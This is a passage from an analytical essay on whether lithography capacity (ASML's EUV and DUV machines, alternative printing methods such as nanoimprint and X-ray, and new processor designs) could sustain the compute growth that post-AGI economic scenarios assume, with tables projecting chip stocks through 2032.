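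Electricity might be harder to expand. Utilities are the slowest important sector in Binder's model of an automated economy, so a data centre that needs 2.7 times as much power would add demand to a sector that is already holding back growth.

DUV machines could become scarce too. Suppose an immersion machine makes 200 exposures an hour, runs 90% of the time, and exposes each 7 nm wafer 34 times, as in ASML's old estimate. It could process about 46,000 wafers a year, and matching a gigawatt of Rubin a year would take three to four machines. ASML's 130 machines could supply about 36 gigawatts if they all went to 7 nm AI chips. But memory fabs and leading-edge fabs also need DUV machines, and leading-edge fabs use them for most of the lithography on a 3 nm wafer.

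If ASML makes all the increases it is considering, it will produce about 220 immersion machines in 2028. Its EUV output would grow by the same percentage, so going back to older processes would give AI a one-time increase in computing power but probably wouldn't make computing power grow faster through 2028.

That could change if companies other than ASML learned to make the machines. Patel is confident that China will have its own DUV machines by 2030 and guesses that it could make around 100 a year, though he calls this "a shot in the dark". He expects it to have working EUV machines by then too, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production in fabs. An automated economy that had to build its own lithography industry would therefore probably start with DUV. If it could increase DUV production faster than ASML increased EUV production, older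 processes could raise the growth rate of computing power as well.

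## Other ways to print chips and other kinds of processor

An automated economy might get around the shortage of ASML machines by printing chips another way. It might also design processors that need fewer advanced wafers or no HBM. A new printing method would increase the supply of every kind of advanced chip, but EUV's history suggests it would take a long time to arrive. New processors could arrive sooner because existing fabs can make them.

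### How long EUV took

Most of these dates come from Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), which ASML published. The 2006 speed comes from *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* and the 2010 speed from WikiChip.

| Year | Step | Wafers an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presents his first EUV images | |
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme | |
| 2006 | ASML ships prototypes to two research centres | Less than 0.05 |
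| 2010 | A pre-production machine reaches Samsung | Up to 10 |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production machine | |
| 2017–2018 | Machines with 250-watt light sources are fast enough for volume production | 125 |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-made chips | |
| 2020 | ASML ships its 100th EUV machine | |

Nine years passed between ASML's pre-production extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine and phones with chips made using EUV. The light source caused much of the delay, since it produced only 10 watts in 2010. Chipmakers also had to improve their masks, photoresists and design software, which took one or two generations of chips. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had once predicted that volume production would come in 2006.

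The winning method also took nine years, and most of its rivals never reached mass production. Hofman mentions electron beams and ion beams as serious alternatives at the time. IBM and NTT spent years on a form of X-ray lithography before giving up, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). A new method that works in the laboratory today could easily take a decade to reach mass production, and it probably has a less than even chance of reaching it at all.

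### Stamps, X-rays and electron beams

Canon's nanoimprint machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, presses a patterned mask into the resist like a stamp. It needs no EUV light or Zeiss mirrors, and the wavelength of light doesn't limit how fine the pattern can be. Its minimum line width is 14 nm, about the same as a standard EUV machine's. Canon launched the machine in October 2023 and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas a year later (Canon 2024).

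Defects are the main worry, because the mask touches the wafer. A stray particle can damage the mask, which then prints the same flaw repeatedly. Patsnap, which sells patent-search software, reports that Canon's pilot machine of 2015–2016 processed 15 wafers an hour and left about one defect per cm². Each mask lasted for fewer than 100 wafers. The current machine reaches 90 wafers an hour. TSMC's good processes have 0.1 defects per cm² in total. On a chip with 20 nanoimprinted layers, those layers would use up that total if each added just 0.005 defects per cm², which is 1/200 of the pilot machine's rate.

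Nanoimprint may suit simpler products first. A Chinese startup says it can use the method to make optical chips without DUV machines, but there is disagreement about the likely volumes and yields, and about whether the method would work for other chips (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*).

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer patterns, but they are very hard to focus. IBM and NTT instead put the mask right next to the wafer and let the X-rays cast its shadow. There were no optics to shrink the image, so the mask needed features as small as the chip's. Both companies eventually decided they couldn't solve the problems of making such masks.

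The American startup Substrate is trying to revive X-ray lithography, using a particle accelerator as the X-ray source. It claims to print 12 nm features, according to The Edge Singapore, but keeps the details secret. Reuters couldn't verify its images, according to Particle News' *Substrate touts X-ray lithography breakthrough*. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, pointed out that the company had nothing for sale. Good images of small features are weak evidence of speed, low defect rates or accurate alignment between layers.

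Substrate wants to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade (van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*). The $100,000 figure is much higher than the $20,000 to $30,000 that Futurum's prices imply for Rapidus wafers. Compared with those wafers, a cost of $10,000 would be a two- to threefold reduction.

Another American startup, Inversion Semiconductor, plans to make near-X-ray light by firing a powerful laser into gas. It says this could make chipmaking 15 times faster. It also says a test machine is years away, and its laser is about 30 metres long, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026).

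An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask. Mask makers already use such beams, but the beams are slow because each draws one spot at a time. If the resist needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per cm² and the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, one layer needs about 0.01 coulombs. A 10-nanoampere beam would take 12 days to deliver that charge. Exposing 100 wafers an hour would require about 30,000 of these beams at once. Electrons repel each other, so packing the beams together tends to blur the pattern.

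TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production* reports that the startup hopes to cut the time to print a wafer from two weeks to five minutes by using many electron sources in parallel. The startup has built and tested the electron source, but not a complete machine. Even at that speed, the machine would process 12 wafers an hour, about as many as ASML's 2010 machine.

### A brighter light for ASML's machines

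The American company xLight has a more modest plan to replace only the light source. In its free-electron laser, an accelerator sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through a long row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. The light pushes the electrons into bunches that emit in step, which makes the beam extremely bright. In his slides *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, xLight's Nicholas Kelez shows one laser supplying ten lithography machines and promises 3,000 watts in the third generation.

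These are xLight's claims about a laser it is still building. The US government finalised a $150 million award for the prototype in June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The company plans to start using the prototype at a research site in Albany, New York, in 2028.

ASML's own sources are also improving. It expects its machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026), compared with 220 for the NXE:3800E as rated. If that gain comes entirely from doubling the light from 500 watts to 1,000, as in Patel's forecast, a wafer now takes about 11 seconds of exposure and 5.5 seconds of moving and aligning. More light shortens only the exposure:

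| Light source | Seconds per wafer | Wafers an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 watts | 16.4 | 220 |
| 1,000 watts | 10.9 | 330 |
| 3,000 watts | 7.3 | 495 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 660 |

On this rough estimate, xLight's third generation would raise output per machine by half compared with ASML's source in 2030. That would be a valuable one-time gain, especially if fabs could fit the laser to machines they already own. But the light still has to go through an ASML machine with Zeiss mirrors, so the number of machines the industry can make would still limit chip output. xLight also has to show that the laser almost never stops, because one failure could idle ten machines.

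### China's EUV programme

China is trying to copy ASML's approach. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but hadn't made any chips by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The biggest gap is in optics, where the researchers have struggled to get mirrors like Zeiss's.

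In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with 90% Chinese parts and an output of just over 15 watts. That is slightly more than ASML had in 2010 and about a seventeenth of the 250 watts ASML needed for volume production. The comparison is loose because Langdao doesn't state where it measured the power (EconoTimes, *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable lithography machine within a decade.

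EUV's history suggests a similar date. A research centre made the first full-size EUV test chips in 2008, 11 years before the first phones with EUV-made chips. If China makes its first EUV chips between 2028 and 2030 and then takes just as long, it will reach volume production around 2040. It might take only half as long, and get there in 2034 or 2035, because its engineers know that EUV works and have ASML's design to copy.

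China is further along with DUV. A state-owned company has begun producing immersion machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Output would have to grow about 70% a year after 2027 to reach Patel's guess of 100 a year by 2030. The machines also need more testing, and JP Morgan analysts note that chipmakers care about yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

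### What AI researchers could speed up

AIs could do much of this development work far faster than people. They could simulate plasmas, design mirrors and resists, and reject most bad ideas before anyone built anything. They might also avoid delays caused by scepticism. Kinoshita's audience in 1986 seemed unwilling to believe his images were real, and reviewers of an early American proposal said nobody would ever need to print 100 nm features on silicon chips (VerWey quotes both reactions). ASML didn't start its programme until 1997.

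Someone would still have to build each version of the machine and run wafers through it. At ASML's present pace, it takes about a year to build a machine, install it and process one full set of wafers. ASML needed 11 years and four further versions to get from the 2006 prototype to machines for volume production. If AI did all the design and analysis instantly, four versions would take about four years, or a minimum of one year if it got the design right on the first version.

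Some tests take a long time however clever the researchers are. Running ten machines at once finds random faults ten times as fast, but observing how a mirror or a laser behaves after 3,000 hours of use takes at least four months. Simulations might predict some of this wear, but engineers would have to check those predictions on real machines. They would also have to count defects on printed wafers, measure how well the layers line up from one machine to the next, and test the finished chips for reliability.

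After that, suppliers would need to make the new machines in large numbers. A method that is still a prototype when AGI arrives therefore probably wouldn't add much chip capacity for five or six years. It could matter a great deal later, particularly if ordinary factories could make its parts. Scenarios in which the economy doubles within weeks or days depend on a much more radical technology, the molecular manufacturing of Davidson and Hadshar's third stage.

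### Processors with the model built in

Ordinary AI chips can run any model, but they spend much of their time and energy fetching the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory. The Canadian startup Taalas builds the weights into the chip's wiring instead. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024 that is far smaller than the ones that run the best agents. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, costs a twentieth as much to build as conventional hardware and uses a tenth of the power.

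The design needs no HBM, which is an advantage while memory is the main bottleneck. TSMC makes the chip on its 6 nm process, which uses only a little EUV. The chip is about the size of an H100 and holds 8 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need around 125 chips, or roughly two wafers. Connecting that many chips would reduce the speed somewhat, and they would still need memory for each user's context.

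The bigger drawback is that nobody can update the model much once its weights are built into the chip. Taalas says it can turn a new model into chips in two months, because only two layers of the chip change. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, better models on ordinary chips would cancel out a 20-fold cost advantage for built-in weights in a little over a year. Built-in weights would make more sense after AGI if companies wanted to run the same model for years.

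### Wafer-sized processors

Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from an entire wafer. The processor keeps the model in memory circuits on the wafer itself, which supply data much faster than HBM does. It runs current models. In May 2025, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second per user on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, compared with about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell.

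That 2.5-fold gain measures speed for each user, not work done per wafer. TSMC makes the wafer-sized processor on its 5 nm process, and each one holds 44 GB. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 GB, so it needs 12 whole wafers. Two Nvidia B300s can hold the same model with four processor dies, which take up about a fifteenth of a wafer, plus their HBM. Wafer-sized processors ease the memory shortage but use far more of the advanced wafers that Patel expects to run short later.

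Groq, another American company, used the same kind of on-chip memory in a 14 nm chip that needs neither EUV nor HBM. Older fabs can therefore make processors for language models, but Groq needed 576 of these chips, each holding only 230 MB, to run a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Analogue and optical computing

An analogue chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet. The memory does the multiplication and addition itself, so the weights don't have to move. The results are slightly inaccurate because the cells vary and drift over time.

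IBM researchers reported the best-known test in *Nature* in 2023. They ran a speech recognition model on 14 nm chips with almost the same accuracy as ordinary software, and measured up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. An H100 is rated at about 3 trillion per watt for 8-bit arithmetic. But an ordinary computer did some of the work, and the model had only 45 million weights spread over five chips. At that density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 110,000 chips.

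Optical processors represent numbers as the strength of light beams and multiply them as the light passes through the chip. In *Nature* in 2025, the American company Lightmatter described a processor made without EUV that ran image recognition and a small language model from 2018, and played Atari games. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt for 16-bit arithmetic. The optical processor was less efficient partly because it must repeatedly convert signals between light and electricity.

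Light may be more useful for connecting chips than for doing arithmetic. Dylan Patel's main objection to running large models on many 7 nm chips was the slow links between them. Optical links carry more data over longer distances than copper wires, and they use less power. If optical links became cheap and plentiful, they would make chips from older fabs more useful without requiring a new kind of processor.

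## Testing the scenario claims against chip supply

New ways of printing chips probably won't add much capacity in the first five years after AGI, so until then the supply of advanced AI chips will depend largely on EUV machines. Growth in the computing power that fabs produce each year breaks down like this:

growth in output = growth in EUV machines × growth in wafers per machine × growth in computing power per wafer × change in AI's share of wafers

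The calculation in this section is original. It combines published figures with new assumptions, including the assumption that memory, packaging, electricity and other chipmaking equipment all keep up with lithography. The results are therefore closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

### The four terms

| Term | Assumption after 2028 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines in use | Varies (three cases) | No fixed ceiling, but growth depends on yearly shipments |
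| Wafers per machine | Constant | The time a machine spends moving and aligning wafers |
| Computing power per wafer | Grows 35% a year | Physical limits eventually; much lower if fabs stop adopting new processes |
| AI's share of wafers | Constant at half | 100%, so it can double only once |

Faster lithography machines don't always finish more wafers, because newer chips can need more exposures per wafer. According to the website Live in the Future, ASML's newest standard model exposes 44% more wafers an hour than the one before. But a 3 nm processor wafer needs more than 20 EUV exposures, compared with 10 to 14 for a 5 nm wafer. If exposures per wafer rise from 12 to 20, the newer machine finishes about 14% fewer wafers an hour than the older one did at 12.

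The figure of 35% growth in computing power per wafer comes from Dean, and that growth depends heavily on new manufacturing processes. He expected Rubin to gain 1.7-fold over Blackwell from the move to 3 nm, 1.2-fold from larger chips and only 1.1-fold from everything else. An automated economy that kept copying the same fab would lose most of this growth.

AI would need about half of EUV capacity in 2028 to sustain the present trend in computing power. The energy research firm Enverus expects a much smaller rise in AI's share, from 20–25% of EUV exposures in 2025 to about 30% in 2030. It also expects the industry to make 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. The forecast of 25 gigawatts looks too low, because Patel estimates that American data centres alone are adding 20 gigawatts in 2026, and 30% of the 700 EUV machines he expects in 2030 could supply about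 60.

### The starting point

Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2028. Under ASML's current plans, about 535 EUV machines would be in use by then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. About 13 million of these were therefore sold in 2025. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 210 million in 2028 and bring the total to about 345 million.

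The machine count gives a lower figure. At Patel's three and a half machines per gigawatt, half of the machines in use during 2028 could make chips for about 70 gigawatts of data centres. That is about 130 million H100-equivalents if each needs 550 watts, as Dean expects for 2027. Patel probably underestimates the machines' speed, and chips should use less power by 2028, so 210 million is possible but high. The growth rates of output don't depend on this number.

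A fab finishes its first wafers on a new machine seven or eight months after ASML ships it, and the chips still need packaging and testing. In the calculation, the machines in place at the end of one year therefore make the next year's chips.

Data centres then have to install the chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation lagged sales by three months, and 12 million if it lagged by six. The stock figures below count finished chips, so the number running would be somewhat lower.

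The calculation also assumes that all EUV machines are equally productive and that nobody retires machines or chips. Other equipment might not keep up with lithography. SEMI forecast in 2025 that spending on equipment for 2 nm and finer processes would rise from $19 billion in 2024 to $43 billion in 2028. That is about 23% a year, slower than ASML's planned 30% growth in EUV shipments, although the forecast predates the 2026 surge in orders.

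### Three paths for EUV machines

In the first path, shipments stay at 110 machines a year. In the second, shipments double every year from 2029. In the third, suppliers first have to build new optics and component plants, so shipments stay flat for one or two years and then jump tenfold.

| Path | Shipped in 2029, 2030 and 2031 | In use at end of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
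| Flat | 110, 110, 110 | 645 (+21%) | 755 (+17%) | 865 (+15%) |
| Doubling | 220, 440, 880 | 755 (+41%) | 1,195 (+58%) | 2,075 (+74%) |
| Jump after one year | 110, 1,100, 1,100 | 645 (+21%) | 1,745 (+171%) | 2,845 (+63%) |
| Jump after two years | 110, 110, 1,100 | 645 (+21%) | 755 (+17%) | 1,855 (+146%) |

The flat path is already close to Patel's forecast for 2030, which doesn't assume AGI. The doubling path would almost immediately exceed 200 EUV machines a year, which is Coleman's test for changing his mind. Even on that path, the number of machines in use would take years to approach annual doubling, because each year's shipments add to a large existing stock.

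Combining machine growth with the other terms gives these stocks of AI chips, in billions of H100-equivalents, with growth from the previous year in brackets:

| Path | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.7 (2.0-fold) | 1.3 (1.8-fold) | 2.2 (1.7-fold) | 3.6 (1.6-fold) |
| Doubling | 0.7 (2.0-fold) | 1.4 (2.0-fold) | 2.8 (2.0-fold) | 6.2 (2.2-fold) |
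| Jump after one year | 0.7 (2.0-fold) | 1.3 (1.8-fold) | 3.4 (2.6-fold) | 8.0 (2.4-fold) |
| Jump after two years | 0.7 (2.0-fold) | 1.3 (1.8-fold) | 2.2 (1.7-fold) | 5.2 (2.4-fold) |

All four rows are the same in 2029 because that year's chips come from machines shipped before AGI arrived. The stock still doubles, but yearly output grows only 1.7-fold, close to the rate Dean expected after 2027. With flat shipments, output growth falls to about 1.5-fold by 2032.

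Electricity supply could limit even the flat path. If the power needed for each new H100-equivalent starts at Dean's 550 watts and falls by a fifth every year, the chips in use at the end of 2032 would need about 900 gigawatts, compared with the 1,350 gigawatts of generating capacity Dean projects for the entire United States in 2027.

### Adding 7 nm chips

Processors made on older processes could fill part of the gap while EUV production grows. If three 7 nm wafers replace one 3 nm wafer, as estimated earlier, each immersion DUV machine can substitute for about half an EUV machine, after allowing for the EUV capacity that the memory chips still need.

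Suppose shipments of immersion machines stay at about 220 a year, the number ASML might reach in 2028, and half of them are used to make 7 nm AI processors from 2029. Suppose chipmakers also convert existing 7 nm lines that process 150,000 wafers a month. AI would then gain the equivalent of 75 EUV machines by the end of 2029, rising to a total of 130 by the end of 2030 and 185 by the end of 2031.

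On the doubling path, this makes AI chip output about a fifth higher than it would otherwise be in each year from 2030. The stock at the end of 2032 is 7.2 billion H100-equivalents instead of 6.2 billion, which puts computing power only two or three months ahead.

If shipments of immersion machines also doubled every year, output in 2032 would be about 75% higher than with EUV alone. This estimate is probably too high because it compares 7 nm wafers with today's 3 nm chips, and 7 nm wafers will fall further behind the leading edge as new processes arrive.

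### How the five classes of claim fare

| Claim | Verdict | What would make it work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two- to threefold growth a year | Fits until 2028; needs an assumption afterwards | AI takes nearly all EUV capacity for a time, or EUV shipments roughly double every year |
| Annual doubling, sustained after AGI | Fits only with an assumption | The number of EUV machines grows about 48% a year while chips keep improving |
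| Tenfold growth within a year | Conflicts | A printing method that ordinary factories can expand very quickly |
| Doubling in weeks | Conflicts | Computing hardware that doesn't come from fabs |
| Digital populations in the billions | Fits only with an assumption | Each worker needs about as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate, or less |

Two- to threefold annual growth could continue for two years after 2028 even with flat EUV shipments. If AI's share of EUV capacity rose from half to all of it over those two years, output would grow 2.4-fold in 2029 and 2.3-fold in 2030. Growth would then slow to 1.6-fold in 2031. Giving AI all of the capacity would leave none for new phone or PC chips, so companies would probably stop well before that point.

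Annual doubling of computing output is more plausible than it first seems, because chips also improve. With 35% more computing power per wafer each year, the number of EUV machines has to grow by only 48% a year, since 1.35 × 1.48 is about 2. Binder finds that an automated economy could double in about a year. If the number of EUV machines also doubled each year, computing output would grow 2.7-fold a year.

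Annual doubling of computing would be hard to sustain. Ten years of it from 2028 would take about 27,000 EUV machines, and ASML and any competitors would have to ship nearly 9,000 a year by the end. If chip designs and processes stopped improving, the number of machines would have to double every year as well.

A temporary slowdown wouldn't necessarily rule out a scenario with annual doubling. If shipments jump tenfold after two flat years, computing power grows 15-fold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032, which averages almost one doubling a year. But someone looking at the figures for 2030 and 2031 would see growth slowing and might wrongly conclude that AGI had made little difference.

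Raising output tenfold in one year would take 3.7 times as many EUV machines, even if AI's share doubled and computing power per wafer rose 35% that year. That means adding about 1,450 machines, 13 times ASML's possible output in 2028. The next tenfold increase would multiply the number of machines by another 7.4, because AI's share couldn't rise any further. On the path where shipments jump tenfold after one year, output grows less than fourfold even in the best year.

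Multiplying the stock of chips by ten in one year is even harder. It would take about 3.1 billion new H100-equivalents, 15 times the output of 2028.

Limits on chip supply affect MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 25-fold annual growth in AI labour much less, because only a factor of 2.5 comes from computing power. If that fell to 1.6 and software efficiency still improved tenfold, AI labour would grow 16-fold a year. Scenario writers can usually get tenfold growth from software without claiming anything extraordinary about fabs.

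An economy could not double every month with chips made in anything like today's fabs. A wafer spends about four months in the fab, so each new batch would have to be big enough for an economy 16 times the size of the one that started it. Building an EUV machine and installing it takes even longer, seven to nine months. Hanson's em economy would need either a different kind of hardware, perhaps made by the very small machines in Davidson and Hadshar's third stage of growth, or to get much of its growth from running ems more efficiently.

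A digital population in the billions requires a large stock of chips, however fast that stock grows. On Carlsmith's central estimate, with chips running at 10% of their rated speed, about 2.3 H100-equivalents can do the work of one full-time employee, so a billion digital workers would need about 2.3 billion. Even on the flat path, the stock reaches that size in early 2032, which is enough if companies use every chip to run workers. If they use only 44% of their computing power that way, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, it takes until late 2033.

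Better software could make a billion workers possible much sooner. If AGI needed a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, the chips of 2028 could run about 1.5 billion workers, provided companies used them for nothing else. If it needed 100 times the central figure, even the fastest path in the table would support only about 35 million workers by the end of 2032. Hanson's scenario of trillions of workers would take about 2.3 trillion H100-equivalents per trillion workers. Without better software, annual doubling wouldn't supply that many until about 2041.

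### Which input matters most

The doubling path gives a stock of 6.2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2032. Changing one input at a time shows how much that result depends on each input. The ranges are judgements about what seems plausible, not measured uncertainties.

| Input | Low assumption | High assumption | Stock at end of 2032 (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV shipments | 110 a year | 1,100 a year from 2030 | 3.6 to 8.0 |
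| Wafers per machine | Falls 5% a year | Rises 10% a year | 5.3 to 8.4 |
| Computing power per wafer | Rises 10% a year | Rises 60% a year | 3.3 to 10.8 |
| AI's share of wafers | 30% from 2028 on | Rises from half to all by 2030 | 3.8 to 11.8 |

No single input dominates over four years. AI's share and the improvement in chips matter slightly more than the number of EUV machines, because both can affect output before many extra machines could arrive.

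Over ten years, EUV shipments affect AI chip output most. Output in 2038 would be 74 times as high if shipments kept doubling as if they stayed flat. Raising the yearly improvement in computing power per wafer from 10% to 60% would make output 42 times as high, and AI's share could only double. Disagreements about computing growth in the 2030s are therefore mainly about how quickly an automated economy could learn to make lithography machines, or something that replaces them.

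The number of digital workers depends more on the computing power each one needs than on any of this. Carlsmith's plausible range for that computing power spans a factor of 10,000.

### A chip supply path that readers can check

The AI 2027 compute forecast is a good model for presenting a scenario's hardware. Dean separates chip production from chip efficiency, gives yearly figures for each, and publishes the spreadsheet. He calls his production forecast "uncertain but informed" and warns that his later sections, on how AI companies use their chips, depend much more on the scenario's fast AI progress. Readers can reject the superintelligence part and still use the chip forecast. But the yearly figures stop at the end of 2027, just when the scenario's AI might start to affect the factories.

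A scenario in which yearly output doubles after AGI could continue with a table like this:

| Year | AI's share of wafers | EUV machines shipped | Machines at year's end | Output (millions of H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 50% | 110 | 535 | 210 |
| 2029 | 59% | 260 | 795 | 420 |
| 2030 | 59% | 380 | 1,175 | 830 |
| 2031 | 59% | 565 | 1,740 | 1,660 |

In 2029, the scenario's first year, ASML would have to ship 260 machines. These would need about 4,700 EUV mirrors, compared with fewer than 1,200 in 2026. Zeiss would need plants for those mirrors almost as soon as AGI arrived, so construction would have to start earlier. ASML would need more space too, since it plans to make at most 110 machines a year in its existing cleanrooms. The writer could solve the problem by having companies invest before AGI, by having robots build and equip the plants within months,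 or by accepting a couple of slower years.

Readers can look for signs of each choice. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, which makes the same argument as Coleman's post, notes that fab construction and equipment orders are visible years before they affect computing power. ASML, for example, plans to update its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027. If it still plans to make no more than about 110 machines a year at that point, a scenario with 260 in 2029 will depend almost entirely on what AGI and robots can do in its first few months.

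The same table should have columns for memory wafers, packaging capacity and electricity, since any of these could run short first. A writer who also estimates the number of digital workers should state the computing power each worker needs and show gains from software separately. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an estimate of a billion workers depends on having ten times as many chips or on using the same chips to run a model that needs a tenth of the computing power per worker.
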